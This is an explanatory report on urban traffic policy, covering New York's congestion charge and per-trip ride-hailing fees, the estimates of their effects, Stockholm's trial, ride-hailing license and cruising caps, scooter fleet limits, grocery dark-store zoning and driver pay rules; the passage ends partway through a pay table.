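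Geofences also miss vehicles whose operators do not take part. Swedish law counted scooters as bicycles, so Stockholm could not ban scooter parking in an area without affecting bicycles too, and it relied on voluntary agreements instead. Seven companies cooperated in 2021, but some newcomers did not. A company that slows its scooters or restricts parking may lose customers to one that does neither. Stockholm gained more power over the companies in 2022, when it began requiring permits for scooter rental, but neither the permits nor the zones affected privately owned scooters. California's emergency orders similarly apply only to vehicles without a human operator on board. During Fleet Week, San Francisco restricted the robotaxis but only discouraged spectators from driving.

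## Congestion charges and per-trip fees

A *cordon charge* is a fee for driving into or within a marked zone. Like a geofence, it relies on a boundary, but it applies to private cars as well as company fleets, and anyone willing to pay can still cross. New York has charged most vehicles entering the busiest part of Manhattan since January 5, 2025. Taxi and ride-hailing passengers pay a separate fee for each trip, which gives the companies different incentives. About a tenth fewer vehicles now enter the zone, but estimates of how much faster traffic moves there range from about 1 to 15 percent.

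### How a flat charge departs from the ideal

A marginal-cost charge in a city would vary with how far a driver goes, at what time and on which streets, because all of these affect how much the driver delays others. A cordon charge depends mainly on whether the car crosses the boundary of the charging zone.

The transport analyst Charles Komanoff built a traffic model that state officials used in writing New York's law. In *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* (2026), he estimates that each minute of driving in central Manhattan delays other vehicles by a combined two minutes. If time is worth 30 cents a minute, as in the two-road example, the ideal charge is 60 cents for each minute of driving.

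| Driving in the zone that day | Delay to others | Ideal charge | New York's peak charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | $3 | $9 |
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | $9 | $9 |
| 60 minutes | 120 minutes | $36 | $9 |

The flat charge overcharges someone who parks just inside the boundary and undercharges someone who drives around for an hour. It also gives drivers no reason to keep the trip short once they have paid. The 30 cents is probably too low for Manhattan, and Komanoff thinks the toll is a small fraction of the full cost of driving.

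The price also changes in one large step, from $2.25 to $9 at 5 a.m. on weekdays. A driver who arrives at 4:59 saves $6.75 over one who arrives two minutes later, although the streets are about equally empty. According to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), the hour before 5 a.m. was the only hour of the weekday in which more vehicles entered than before the charge. Ten-minute counts show cars bunching just before the price rises and just after it falls at 9 p.m. This does little harm before dawn, but a step that large during rush hour could itself cause a queue. Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, cites theoretical work showing that a flat toll captures only part of the benefit of one that varies with time.

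A driver's route affects the charge in only a few cases. Drivers pay nothing if they stay on the highways along Manhattan's two shores, or if their private car stays inside the zone all day.

Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, explain why no city charges the ideal amount. The price would have to change with the street, the hour, the weather and nearby accidents, so drivers could not easily know it in advance. The authority would have to track every car. New York state law also forbids charging a passenger vehicle more than once a day for entering the zone.

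### New York's charges

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), a state authority that also runs the subway and most buses, runs the scheme instead of the city and collects the toll through its bridges and tunnels agency. The state legislature authorized the charge in 2019, and the Federal Highway Administration approved it. Governor Kathy Hochul paused it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to start, and later cut the planned $15 charge for cars to $9. It is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

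The zone covers Manhattan up to and including 60th Street, except for the shore highways. Peak hours are 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends. The rates come from slides by the Citizens Budget Commission, which studies New York's public finances, in the Transportation Research Board webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026).

| Vehicle | Peak | Off-peak | How often |
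|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $9.00 | $2.25 | Once a day |
| Motorcycle | $4.50 | $1.05 | Once a day |
| Single-unit truck | $14.40 | $3.60 | Each entry |
| Multi-unit truck | $21.60 | $5.40 | Each entry |
| Taxi | $0.75 | $0.75 | Each trip |
| Uber or Lyft | $1.50 | $1.50 | Each trip |

The per-trip fee applies to any ride that starts, ends or passes through the zone. The company collects it from the passenger and sends it to the MTA. Ostrovsky and Yang explain that a state review board calculated the fees by dividing the daily charge for a car by the average number of daily trips each kind of vehicle made in the zone. Taxis averaged 12 trips a day and app-based cars six, so a $9 charge gives a fee of 75 cents for taxis and $1.50 for app-based cars.

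These fees are in addition to a state surcharge that began in 2019 and applies up to 96th Street. With both, a taxi passenger pays $3.25 and an Uber or Lyft passenger pays $4.25.

### What a per-trip fee changes for a platform

Suppose a ride-hailing driver instead paid a $9 daily charge to enter the zone. The charge would come to $1.50 a trip if the driver made six trips that day, and 75 cents if the driver made 12. Each extra trip would add nothing to the charge, so the driver and the platform would both want to keep the car in the zone and as busy as possible.

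At $1.50 a trip, the fees total $9 for six trips and $18 for 12. Each ride is more expensive, so some passengers will walk or take the subway. But the fee applies only when someone is in the car. A platform owes no fee for a car that circles empty for an hour, so it can still keep many cars nearby for quick pickups. It could even pay less in fees if the same number of cars made fewer trips.

London's charge is closer to an entry fee. It exempts taxis and charges ride-hailing cars £15 once a day, so a driver who makes 20 trips pays 75 pence for each. Ostrovsky and Yang think this helps explain why London remained heavily congested after raising its charge from £5 in 2003 to £15, though they acknowledge traffic might have been worse without it.

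A charge for each minute in the zone would cost more for longer trips and, if it also applied to empty cars, would cover time spent waiting. Komanoff proposes replacing the new fees with 5 cents a minute for taxis and 10 cents for Uber and Lyft. A ten-minute Uber ride would then pay $1 instead of $1.50, and a 30-minute ride would pay $3. Uber cars without a passenger would pay a separate 5 cents a minute. In slides for TRB's webinar, Komanoff estimated that converting both the old and new surcharges to per-minute fees would increase the scheme's effect on speeds in the zone from 4.3 to 6.4 percent and raise the same revenue. The estimate comes from a model whose predictions for the first year were too optimistic.

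Passengers might reasonably object to a per-minute fee because they would pay more when stuck in traffic, but that is also when an extra car delays others most. The vehicles' GPS devices could already measure the minutes. The city's cap on vehicle licenses limits the number of cars more directly than a fee would.

Delivery companies have an even weaker incentive. A truck that enters before 5 a.m. pays $3.60 and can then drive around the zone all day. If it makes 150 deliveries, the charge comes to 2.4 cents per delivery, or less than 10 cents at the full daytime rate. Even if the company passed on the whole charge, customers would have no noticeable reason to combine orders. Ostrovsky and Yang propose charging delivery vehicles by the trip or mile, using location data that the companies already collect.

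Uber and Lyft belonged to the coalition that campaigned for the charge, according to a list in TRB's webinar. The scheme suits them fairly well, because their passengers pay less per trip than most people who drive in, and they benefit when private cars leave the road.

### How many vehicles stayed away

The MTA found that 11 percent fewer vehicles entered the zone and its shore highways from January to October 2025 than expected without the charge, or about 21.6 million fewer entries. The monthly reduction ranged from 8 to 14 percent.

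The estimate depends on the expected number, which the MTA based on counts from one October Wednesday in each of 2022 and 2023, when about 640,000 vehicles entered. It then adjusted for the season and for weekends, using traffic on the bridges and tunnels. With so few counts and no comparison city, the estimate could be off by a few percentage points, and the MTA has a stake in the result. But entries were below the expected number in every month, so I think it is safe to conclude that they fell.

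The total distance driven in the zone fell less, by an estimated 7.1 percent. This estimate is quite uncertain because it averages two models from the same data company, which estimated drops of 3.7 and 10.5 percent. It is plausible that distance fell less, because many of the drivers who stayed away would have parked soon after arriving, while taxis and delivery vans drive around all day.

Prajapati estimated a much larger effect, a drop of about 42 percent in traffic on streets in the zone relative to Manhattan streets to the north. This is hard to reconcile with the toll counts. The northern streets are also a poor comparison group, because the charge probably changed their traffic too. If drivers who used to enter the zone now park just north of it, the comparison counts them twice, as a loss inside the zone and a gain outside.

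### Why the speed estimates differ

| Source | What it measured | Comparison | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps study, first version | Roads in the zone | Other cities | +15% |
| Google Maps study, revised | Roads in the zone | Other cities | +11% |
| MTA | Roads in the zone and shore highways, peak hours | Same months of 2024 | +4.6% |
| Citizens Budget Commission | Taxi and ride-hailing trips entirely inside the zone | 2024 | About +1% |

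The 15 percent figure comes from *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), which uses speeds from Google Maps. The revised version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, lowers the figure to 11 percent. It uses a *synthetic control*, which combines data from other cities to estimate how New York's speeds would have changed without the charge.

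The choice of comparison probably explains most of the gap between these figures and the others. Komanoff had predicted that traffic in the zone would speed up by 4 to 5 percent, but taxi and Uber records showed almost no gain over the year before. The same records showed that speeds had fallen about 5 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, as delivery traffic and other pressures grew.

According to the Citizens Budget Commission, trips inside the zone averaged 8.45 mph in 2024 and 8.50 mph in 2025. If speeds would otherwise have dropped by another 5 percent, to 8.03 mph, the charge made traffic about 6 percent faster than it would have been. The same adjustment raises the MTA's 4.6 percent gain to about 10 percent, close to the revised Google Maps figure. But this adjustment assumes that speeds would have kept falling at the same rate. Bus speeds in the zone had been falling by only about 2 percent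 a year, and a decline of that size would put the MTA's estimate nearer 7 percent.

The estimates also depend on which months they cover. In the MTA's figures, weekday speeds were 8.6 percent higher in March 2025 than a year earlier, but only 2.1 percent higher in October. The first Google Maps paper appeared in March, so it could cover only the charge's first weeks. I put most weight on the revised 11 percent as an estimate of the charge's effect, because it accounts for changes that other cities also experienced. Drivers comparing traffic with 2024 would have noticed a much smaller improvement.

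Speeds rose more on the routes into the zone than inside it. Morning speeds on the bridges and tunnels into the zone rose by an average of 23 percent, and in the Holland Tunnel they rose from 10.8 to 16.2 mph. Ostrovsky and Yang argue that this is because private cars make up more of the traffic there. Inside the zone, private cars are only about a third of traffic, and about half is taxis and ride-hailing cars, which the charge affects much less.

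Traffic also sped up outside the zone, especially on roads that lead to it. Cook and colleagues attribute this to roads being so full that removing a few cars has a large effect on speed, as in the steeper version of the two-road example. Uncharged trips vastly outnumber charged ones, so small time savings on each uncharged trip add up to most of the benefit to drivers. Many people in New York save time without ever paying the charge, whereas drivers in the two-road example gained nothing unless the authority returned the money.

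### Stockholm's trial

New York has never switched its charge off, so every estimate of the charge's effect has to assume how much traffic there would have been without it. Stockholm provides a more direct test because it ran a cordon charge as a trial from January to July 2006, stopped it, and brought it back permanently in August 2007. Traffic fell by about 20 percent during the trial, according to research by Jonas Eliasson that Prajapati summarizes, and the reduction lasted after the charge became permanent.

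In the year between, traffic rose again, though not quite to its old level. Another factor, such as fuel prices, could explain this pattern only if its effect had appeared, faded and returned when the charge did. The incomplete rebound suggests that some drivers kept habits they had formed during the trial. If so, comparing the charged months with the uncharged ones that followed would understate the charge's effect.

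Stockholm's experience is strong evidence that a cordon charge can reduce traffic and keep it down. It is less useful for predicting the size of the effect in Manhattan, where taxis and ride-hailing cars make up much of the traffic.

### Ride-hailing trips in New York and Chicago

The MTA's evaluation reports average daily trips to, from and within the zone for January to September of each year.

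| Service | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft | 225,998 | 215,809 | −4.5% |
| Yellow taxis | 79,963 | 93,794 | +17.3% |
| All taxis and for-hire cars | 308,110 | 312,428 | +1.4% |

The higher fee on Uber and Lyft did not necessarily move passengers into taxis, because Uber and Lyft trips were falling and taxi trips were growing before the charge began. Uber and Lyft trips fell by 1.8 percent in 2024, and taxi trips had been growing since March of that year. A city program also lets ride-hailing apps send passengers to yellow taxis, so some of the passengers who seemed to leave Uber may have ordered a taxi through its app. Such rides grew from 10 percent of yellow taxi trips in 2024 to 23 percent in 2025. If those shares also hold in the zone, taxi trips booked through the apps rose by about 13,600 a day, which is nearly the whole increase in taxi trips.

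The fee did not make driving noticeably more efficient either. Taxis, Ubers and Lyfts drove 0.7 percent fewer miles in the zone, and their utilization rate, measured by distance, went from 61.8 to 61.9 percent. A small fee that does not apply to empty cars would be expected to have little effect, although other changes may have hidden a modest one.

Chicago created a much larger price difference. In January 2020 it raised its tax on a solo ride-hailing trip to or from downtown at busy times from 72 cents to $3, but left taxis out of the increase. Ostrovsky and Yang cite a 2024 study by Mario Leccese that found that passengers switched from ride-hailing to taxis. Those passengers still travel by car on the same streets, so the fall in ride-hailing trips overstates the reduction in traffic. The tax's longer-term effect is hard to judge because the pandemic emptied downtown about ten weeks after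 the increase.

### Who pays the per-trip fee

*Pass-through* is the share of a fee that is added to the customer's price. Suppose a ride costs $20 and the authority adds a $1.50 fee. If the passenger pays $21.50, pass-through is 100 percent. If the platform lowers its price by 50 cents to keep customers, the passenger pays $21 and pass-through is two-thirds. The other 50 cents comes out of the platform's commission or the driver's pay.

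New York adds the fee to the passenger's bill, but a platform can adjust the rest of the fare, so the bill does not show who bears the cost. The MTA's evaluation of taxis and ride-hailing covers trips and distance, not fares. Researchers could use the city's trip records to compare fares and driver pay for similar trips on either side of the charging zone's boundary.

A fee like this reduces trips by raising the price. A common complaint is that passengers pay while the company carries on as before, but the company loses some customers if it passes the fee on and earns less on each ride if it absorbs it. A more serious problem is that $1.50 may be too small to change many people's plans, particularly those of business travelers whose employers pay.

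### Fairness between drivers

A flat charge takes a larger share of income from poorer drivers. Someone who drives in at peak times 20 days a month pays $2,160 a year. That is 4.9 percent of $44,500, roughly the median income in the poorest fifth of the New York area's neighborhoods, and 1.2 percent of $182,000, roughly the median in the richest fifth. A discount for low-income drivers halves the peak charge after the first ten trips each month, which reduces the yearly cost to $1,620, or 3.6 percent of the lower income.

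Supporters reply that most people never pay the charge, since more than 70 percent of travelers to the zone use public transit. Speeds also rose at least as much in the poorest neighborhoods as elsewhere, according to the Public Policy Institute's (2025) summary of the first Google Maps paper. Both points are good evidence about groups, but a night-shift worker with no practical alternative to driving still pays every day.

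Ostrovsky and Yang object to charging different kinds of vehicle different amounts. A commuter who drives in and back out pays $4.50 for each direction, six times the new fee for a taxi ride. The older surcharge narrows this gap a lot, bringing the total to $3.25 for a taxi passenger and $4.25 for an Uber passenger. But Ostrovsky and Yang assume that taxis and Ubers are empty half the time, so each ride causes about twice as much driving as the ride itself. A fee that also covered the empty driving would have to be about $9 a trip to match the commuter's.

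The MTA defends the lower fee as a way to protect drivers' jobs. Owners of taxi medallions, the permits to run yellow taxis, would also lose money if fewer people took taxis. Ostrovsky and Yang suggest charging taxis the full amount and giving each medallion owner a fixed yearly payment from the proceeds. Because the payment would not depend on the number of trips, it would support the owners without encouraging more driving.

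People near the zone worried that drivers avoiding the charge would bring traffic and dirty air to their streets. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), released in August, controls for many other influences and found that pollution had generally held steady or improved slightly at all the locations studied, including neighborhoods officials had identified as vulnerable. These results make it unlikely that the charge diverted much pollution. They also cast doubt on the 22 percent drop in fine-particle pollution from a Cornell study, which Hochul cited in the MTA's *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026).

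### What the money pays for

The charge raised $578 million in 2025, according to the Citizens Budget Commission. State law dedicates the revenue to transit, where it supports $15 billion of work, including new subway signals, elevators and trains. Drivers who keep paying may object that the money goes to other travelers. Supporters reply that better transit gives some drivers an alternative and leaves more room on the road for the rest. Komanoff expects these improvements to eventually double or triple the charge's effect on traffic speeds, but large transit projects can take many years, so today's drivers may pay long before they see that benefit.

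The need for revenue can also conflict with the aim of reducing traffic. If every driver stayed away, the charge would raise no money for the subway. The $9 charge is far from that point, because most vehicles still come. But the need for revenue still gives the MTA a reason to prefer a charge that many people pay, which may not be the one that best reduces traffic.

### The federal attempt to end the charge

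Donald Trump had promised to end the scheme, and in February 2025 the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told New York that the federal government was withdrawing its approval. The MTA sued and kept collecting the toll. In April, Duffy threatened to withhold other approvals and funding, and in May, Judge Lewis Liman temporarily blocked the government from acting on those threats.

On March 3, 2026, Liman ruled for the MTA. He found that the federal agencies had no authority to rescind their approval, according to Washington Examiner's *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government* (2026). He also called the termination "arbitrary and capricious," according to 6sqft's *Congestion pricing lives on* (2026), but did not bar future attempts.

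The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in June. *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King* (Colon 2026), an article on the pro-transit site Streetsblog, describes the government's two main arguments. The first is that the approval was a contract, so a specialized court for claims against the government should have heard the case. The second is that an agency can reconsider an approval when circumstances or its priorities change. New York's agencies replied that the government cannot abandon a cooperative agreement without justification.

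In July 2026, the same appeals court upheld the charge in a separate case brought by two suburban counties. The counties had argued that the charge discriminated against their residents and restricted the right to travel (Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* summarizes the claims).

The federal position became less clear on November 18, 2026, when the Federal Highway Administration offered large cities $100 million in grants for managing traffic and listed cordon pricing among the projects eligible for funding, as Nessen (2026) reported in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*. The transportation department later removed those words from the online announcement. Two days after the announcement, the MTA's lawyer wrote to the appeals court that it contradicted the government's claim that its priorities had changed. *MTA Lawyer To Judge* (Meyer and Colon,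 2026) reports that the federal appeal was still pending on November 30 and that the MTA had by then successfully defended the charge in nine lawsuits.

If the appeals court accepts that an agency may withdraw its approval whenever its priorities change, other cities will find it riskier to build a scheme that needs federal approval. New York has already borrowed against its toll revenue, and such a ruling would let a new administration cut off that revenue while the debt remained.

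## Limits on the number of vehicles and delivery depots

A cap limits the number of vehicles and lets the cost of getting a place vary, while a congestion charge sets the price of using the streets instead. New York has limited licenses for ride-hailing vehicles since 2018, but its attempt to limit how long they drive around empty failed in court. Other cities have limited the number of rental scooters, or used planning law to control where grocery-delivery companies can open depots.

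### A fixed number or a fixed price

Suppose a city wants 10,000 ride-hailing cars operating each day. It expects that a daily fee of $10 would result in that number, and that each extra dollar would keep another 500 cars away. If the forecast is right, charging the $10 fee would have the same effect as issuing 10,000 licenses.

| Demand | Cars with a $10 fee | Cars with a cap | Value of a license for one day |
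|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 7,000 | 10,000 | $4 |
| As expected | 10,000 | 10,000 | $10 |
| Higher than expected | 13,000 | 10,000 | $16 |

If demand is high, the choice between a cap and a fee depends on how quickly the harm from each extra car rises. If every car does $10 of harm a day to others, the city should allow the extra 3,000 cars, because their owners would pay between $10 and $16 a day to operate. A cap that keeps them out wastes $9,000 a day. But if the streets are close to gridlock, the harm from one more car might rise by $1 for every 100 cars above 10,000. The best number is then 10,500. The cap costs $1,500 a day by keeping out 500 cars, while the fee costs $37,500 a day by letting in 2,500 too many.

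The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator is unsure of demand, a cap is safer if each addition does much more harm than the last, and a fee is safer if each does about the same harm. The city can correct its mistakes by changing the fee or issuing more licenses, though existing license holders have reason to oppose new ones.

### New York stops issuing licenses

The number of for-hire vehicles in New York grew from fewer than 40,000 in 2010 to more than 120,000 in 2019. These include Uber and Lyft cars and traditional car services, but not yellow taxis. Average weekday speeds in Midtown fell from 6.1 to 4.3 mph between 2010 and 2018. These figures come from the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York’s For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019), a study that the city council ordered.

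The app companies kept many cars on the road so that passengers would not wait long. As a result, drivers spent over 40 percent of their working time without a passenger. For an average 20-minute trip in Manhattan south of 96th Street, a driver spent about eight minutes waiting for a request and five and a half minutes driving to the pickup.

Sources disagree on how much ride-hailing contributed to the slowdown. Reason's *New York City Votes To Cap Uber and Lyft, Regulate Drivers' Pay* cited a 2016 city report that attributed it mainly to freight, construction and population growth. However, *The marginal congestion of a taxi in New York City* (Mangrum and Molnar, 2020) attributed most of Midtown's slowdown since 2013 to ride-hailing. It also found that an earlier decision to allow more taxis had cut local speeds by 8 to 9 percent, which is good evidence that extra cars for hire slow traffic.

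In August 2018 New York's city council stopped new for-hire vehicle licenses for a year. The city was the first in the US to cap ride-hailing vehicles, according to CNN (2018). The freeze exempted wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and owners could renew the licenses they had. The Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) also had to process pending applications, so the fleet grew by another 5,000 vehicles by May 2019. Before the freeze, owners let about 33 percent of licenses lapse. That share fell to between 25 and 28 percent, probably because an owner who gave up a license could no longer get another.

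The freeze limited vehicles rather than drivers, so Uber planned to ask drivers to share their cars with new drivers. Uber also challenged the law in court. Judge Lyle Frank of the New York Supreme Court, the state's trial court, dismissed the case in *Zehn-NY LLC v City of New York* (2019). He reasoned that the power to regulate a business includes deciding how many licenses to issue, and that regulation would otherwise be "toothless."

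### The limit on empty driving

The city's study used an economic model to compare the license cap with a *cruising cap*, a limit on the share of time a company's cars could spend without passengers in the core. The table shows the predicted changes for the evening peak in 2020, relative to taking no action.

| Policy | Ride-hailing hours in the core | Waiting time in the core | Waiting time elsewhere |
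|---|---|---|---|
| License cap | −4% | +3% | +15% |
| Cruising cap of 31% | −21% | +11% | −3% |
| Both | −24% | +13% | +9% |

The license cap does little to reduce traffic in the core because licensed drivers can still go where business is best. The cruising cap makes companies send surplus cars elsewhere. For-hire vehicles made up nearly 30 percent of Manhattan traffic, so cutting their hours by 21 percent would remove roughly 6 percent of total traffic, while a 4 percent cut would remove only about 1 percent.

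The city also considered charging for each minute in the core, but it had no legal power to do so. The study estimated that a fee with a comparable effect could more than double the average fare there. The city also considered giving companies tradable credits for time in the core, but rejected this as too complicated.

In August 2019 the TLC extended the license cap and adopted the cruising cap, which required companies to reduce their empty time from about 41 percent to 36 percent by February 2020 and 31 percent by that August. Gizmodo's *Uber Lyft Win Court Fight* reported that Uber and Lyft prepared by locking drivers out of their apps at certain times or in certain areas.

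A limit on the percentage of empty time does not limit traffic directly. Suppose a company's cars spend 590 hours with passengers and 410 without. The company could meet a 31 percent limit by cutting the empty hours to 265, which reduces the total from 1,000 hours to 855. But it could also keep all 410 empty hours and attract enough passengers to fill 913 hours, which raises the total to 1,323.

Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, describes a model by Zhang and Nie in which companies similarly lower fares in the crowded center to fill their cars, and traffic gets worse. In the city's model, companies also cut fares first, but their commissions could not fall below a minimum, and they then had to remove cars. The models therefore differ on how far companies would cut fares to win passengers before sending drivers away. Komanoff, in *Not So Fast*, also disputed the mayor's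 forecast that the rules would raise evening speeds by up to 10 percent.

No one could test these predictions, because Judge Frank of the New York Supreme Court annulled the cruising cap on December 23, 2019, before it took effect (*Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn*, 2019). He objected mainly that the TLC counted the drive to a passenger as cruising, even though its own explanation of the rule blamed congestion on cars waiting for their next request. He also found little reason for choosing 31 percent, and criticized the TLC for not sharing its economic model with the companies or answering objections from community and business groups.

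The definition made a large difference because waiting for a request took about 24 percent of the driver's time in the study's average trip. If the TLC had counted only that time, the industry would already have been below 31 percent. The TLC could have argued for including both, since a car on its way to a passenger takes up as much of the street as one without a request, but it had not done so in its rule. The ruling left the license cap in place. The city appealed, and the appeal was still pending in March 2021 (Appellate Division, First Department, *Zehn-NY LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn*, 2021).

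### Electric cars and the cap in 2026

The 2019 rules also exempted battery-electric cars, to encourage cleaner vehicles and private investment in chargers. The city later ended that exemption but brought it back in October 2023. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' group, objected that unlimited electric cars would flood the streets and undo drivers' economic gains, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber Lyft* (2023).

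A court blocked the plan that November, after drivers had had 26 days to apply. Individuals rather than rental companies received 91 percent of the licenses issued in that window, according to Gothamist's *Why Teslas are suddenly dominating NYC Ubers and Lyfts*. The Rideshare Guy, a trade podcast, puts the number of licenses released at about 10,000. An exemption for cleaner cars can therefore defeat a cap within weeks, because an electric car takes up as much road as any other.

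The TLC now reviews the cap each year. In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026), it decided to allow new licenses only for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. New York City had 103,618 for-hire vehicles in good standing, 14 percent fewer than in August 2019. Of the 1,241 new licenses in the previous year, 1,206 were for accessible vehicles.

Owners can still replace a gasoline car with an electric one and keep the license, and 959 did so that year. The city also requires Uber and Lyft to use electric or accessible vehicles for 25 percent of their trips in 2026, but the TLC's incoming chair told the council in budget testimony (NYC TLC, 2026) that drivers and small businesses had borne most of the cost.

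### What the cap did to traffic and waiting times

There is no good direct estimate of the license cap's effect on traffic. The effect is hard to separate from those of a state surcharge and a minimum pay rule for drivers, which both began in February 2019, and of the pandemic a year later. Wang, Du and Lee (2024), in *Ridesourcing regulation and traffic speeds*, compared speeds just before and after the city stopped accepting new driver applications in April 2019. Traffic sped up significantly, but the improvement seems to have been temporary. The application freeze limited drivers, so the result does not measure the vehicle cap's effect.

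Rosaia (2020), in *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, simulated a much harsher restriction than New York's. Raising the cost of a license to $10,000 a year cut the number of drivers from about 85,000 to 13,500, but ride-hailing traffic fell by only about 7 percent, presumably because the remaining drivers worked much longer hours. The overall loss from the policy was about $200 million a year. A fee of $5 for each hour driven in the central business district reduced traffic by 8.5 percent and idle time by 20 percent, with little harm to passengers. The simulation suggests that a city concerned about traffic should target hours on the road rather than licenses, although New York had no power to impose such a fee on its own.

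Passengers do not seem to have waited much longer under the cap. The study had predicted longer waits outside the core, partly because it assumed demand there would grow by 50 percent in two years. Instead, waits fell in every borough during the first nine months, while the fleet was still growing. In January 2026 the citywide average was 5.4 minutes, within the range of 4.5 to 6.6 minutes seen since 2018.

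For-hire trips rose by 4.6 percent in the year to December 2025, while the number of vehicles fell slightly, so each licensed vehicle made about 6 percent more trips. Uber also offers yellow taxis in its app, which the cap does not cover, and forwarded more than 800,000 Manhattan requests to them in one recent month. This lets more ride-hailing cars work in the other boroughs, but it also means the cap no longer limits how many vehicles Uber can offer its customers.

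### Who gains from a scarce license

When a city gives away a limited number of licenses, each one becomes valuable to its holder, and drivers without one have to rent. In 2019 amNewYork interviewed an Uber driver who paid $2,000 a month to lease a Nissan Sentra and barely earned the minimum wage. At the time, the TLC estimated that about 20 percent of for-hire drivers were leasing. The Rideshare Guy has since estimated that 30 to 40 percent rent, and describes a growing market in which drivers own their cars and rent only the license.

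An undated offer on Uber's *Vehicle Marketplace* starts at $419 a week before taxes and fees, or about $21,800 a year. This is evidence that renters bear a heavy cost, but without a comparable price from before the cap, it doesn't show how much the cap added. The price also includes a car, so it doesn't show what the license alone is worth.

A cap on vehicles may also benefit the platform. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), a theoretical comparison of a vehicle cap, a minimum wage and a trip tax, concludes that a cap hurts drivers because the platform keeps the benefit of limited supply as profit. With fewer cars, the platform can raise fares without paying drivers more. New York's minimum pay rule limits this, but it doesn't help people who want to drive but have no license.

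A city could avoid giving license holders a windfall by auctioning licenses for a few years at a time. In the earlier example, where a license is worth $16 a day, the city could collect up to that amount for each one. The gain would then go to the public, but drivers would still have to pay for access.

### Scooter limits that follow demand

Some cities adjust the number of scooters a company may operate based on how much people ride them. Santa Monica, California, did this in a pilot that began in September 2018. Bird and Lime could each start with 750 scooters, and the city could raise or lower a company's limit depending on whether its scooters averaged at least four rides a day.

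In effect, the target fleet is the number of daily rides divided by four, so a company with 3,600 rides a day could justify 900 scooters. Unlike New York's cap, this limit rises and falls with demand, so the city has less need to forecast it.

But the rule rewards companies for placing scooters where they get the most rides, which can leave quieter neighborhoods without any. The higher limit that Los Angeles proposed for companies serving neglected areas would counter this. A ride-based limit also depends on accurate trip counts, because a company that exaggerates its rides can keep a larger fleet.

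### Grocery depots in Amsterdam and Paris

Companies such as Gorillas, Getir and Flink promised to deliver groceries within minutes from small depots near their customers. People call these depots *dark stores* because shoppers generally cannot go in. Neighbors complained about noise, deliveries and couriers' bikes on the sidewalk. Cities could respond through planning law, which controls how owners may use their buildings. Planning law limits where depots can open but does not cap their total number.

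In January 2022 Amsterdam stopped new dark stores from opening for a year while it prepared permanent rules, and it later moved to keep them out of residential areas. The freeze did not automatically close dark stores that were already open. To close one, the city had to show that it broke the zoning rules already in force, for example because a building zoned for a shop had become a distribution center.

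Paris made a similar argument in 2022, when it ordered Gorillas and another delivery company, Frichti, to return nine premises to their previous use. A lower court suspended the orders, but in March 2023 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the suspension. It reasoned that the premises were warehouses because they mainly stored goods for delivery, even if customers could collect orders there. The city's plan restricted turning street-level premises into warehouses, and the companies could not avoid that restriction by calling their depots shops.

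The ruling gave Paris a strong legal tool, but it does not explain most of the closures that followed. Getir, which had bought Gorillas in December 2022, closed its French business in 2023, but it also left seven countries where the ruling did not apply: Spain, Italy and Portugal in 2023, and Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States in 2024. The industry had expanded on investors' money while losing money on deliveries, and that funding became scarce in 2022. Planning rules may have hastened the closures in Paris by ruling out good locations.

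Moving a depot farther from customers can also add to traffic. If a courier delivers one order at a time, each delivery from a depot half a mile away takes a one-mile round trip. Moving the depot to a business park two miles away makes that four miles. The street next to the old depot gets quieter, but couriers pass many more homes on the way to each customer.

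## Pay rules that charge platforms for workers' waiting time

Since February 2019, New York has also tried to reduce empty driving through a rule on drivers' pay. Companies owe more for each trip when drivers spend a smaller share of their time with passengers. Uber and Lyft raised the recorded share by locking drivers out of their apps, and the city rewrote the rule in 2025.

### Why platforms want idle drivers

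Suppose four waiting cars are scattered at random over each square mile of a city. The nearest one is on average a quarter of a mile from a passenger in a straight line, or 1.5 minutes away at 10 mph. With 16 waiting cars, the average distance halves and the pickup takes 45 seconds. If 100 passengers an hour request rides in that square mile, the 12 extra cars save them 75 minutes in total, worth $22.50 at 30 cents a minute. Keeping those cars waiting for the hour takes 12 hours of drivers' time, worth $216 at the same rate.

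A company that pays only for trips gets the shorter waits without paying for the 12 hours. Some drivers may quit if they wait too long, but this matters little to the company as long as others replace them. In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers*, a report for the TLC, Parrott and Reich (2018) concluded that this reliance on idle drivers was a main reason for low hourly pay. Waiting cars also burden other road users by taking up street space.

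### How the formula prices waiting

To set the minimum payment for a trip, the TLC adds an amount per minute for the driver's time to an amount per mile for expenses, then divides the sum by the utilization rate. In an example from TLC's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), drivers are logged in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million, so the utilization rate is 50 percent. The platform must then pay at least $40 for a trip worth $20 before the adjustment. The extra $20 covers the time drivers spend waiting and driving to pickups.

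The formula now uses one utilization rate for time and another for distance. TLC's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026) gives the rates in effect since March 1, 2026. They produce the following minimum pay for a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip in a standard car.

| Part of the trip | Before the adjustment | Utilization rate | After the adjustment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 miles | $0.879 a mile | 68.5% | $1.283 a mile | $9.62 |
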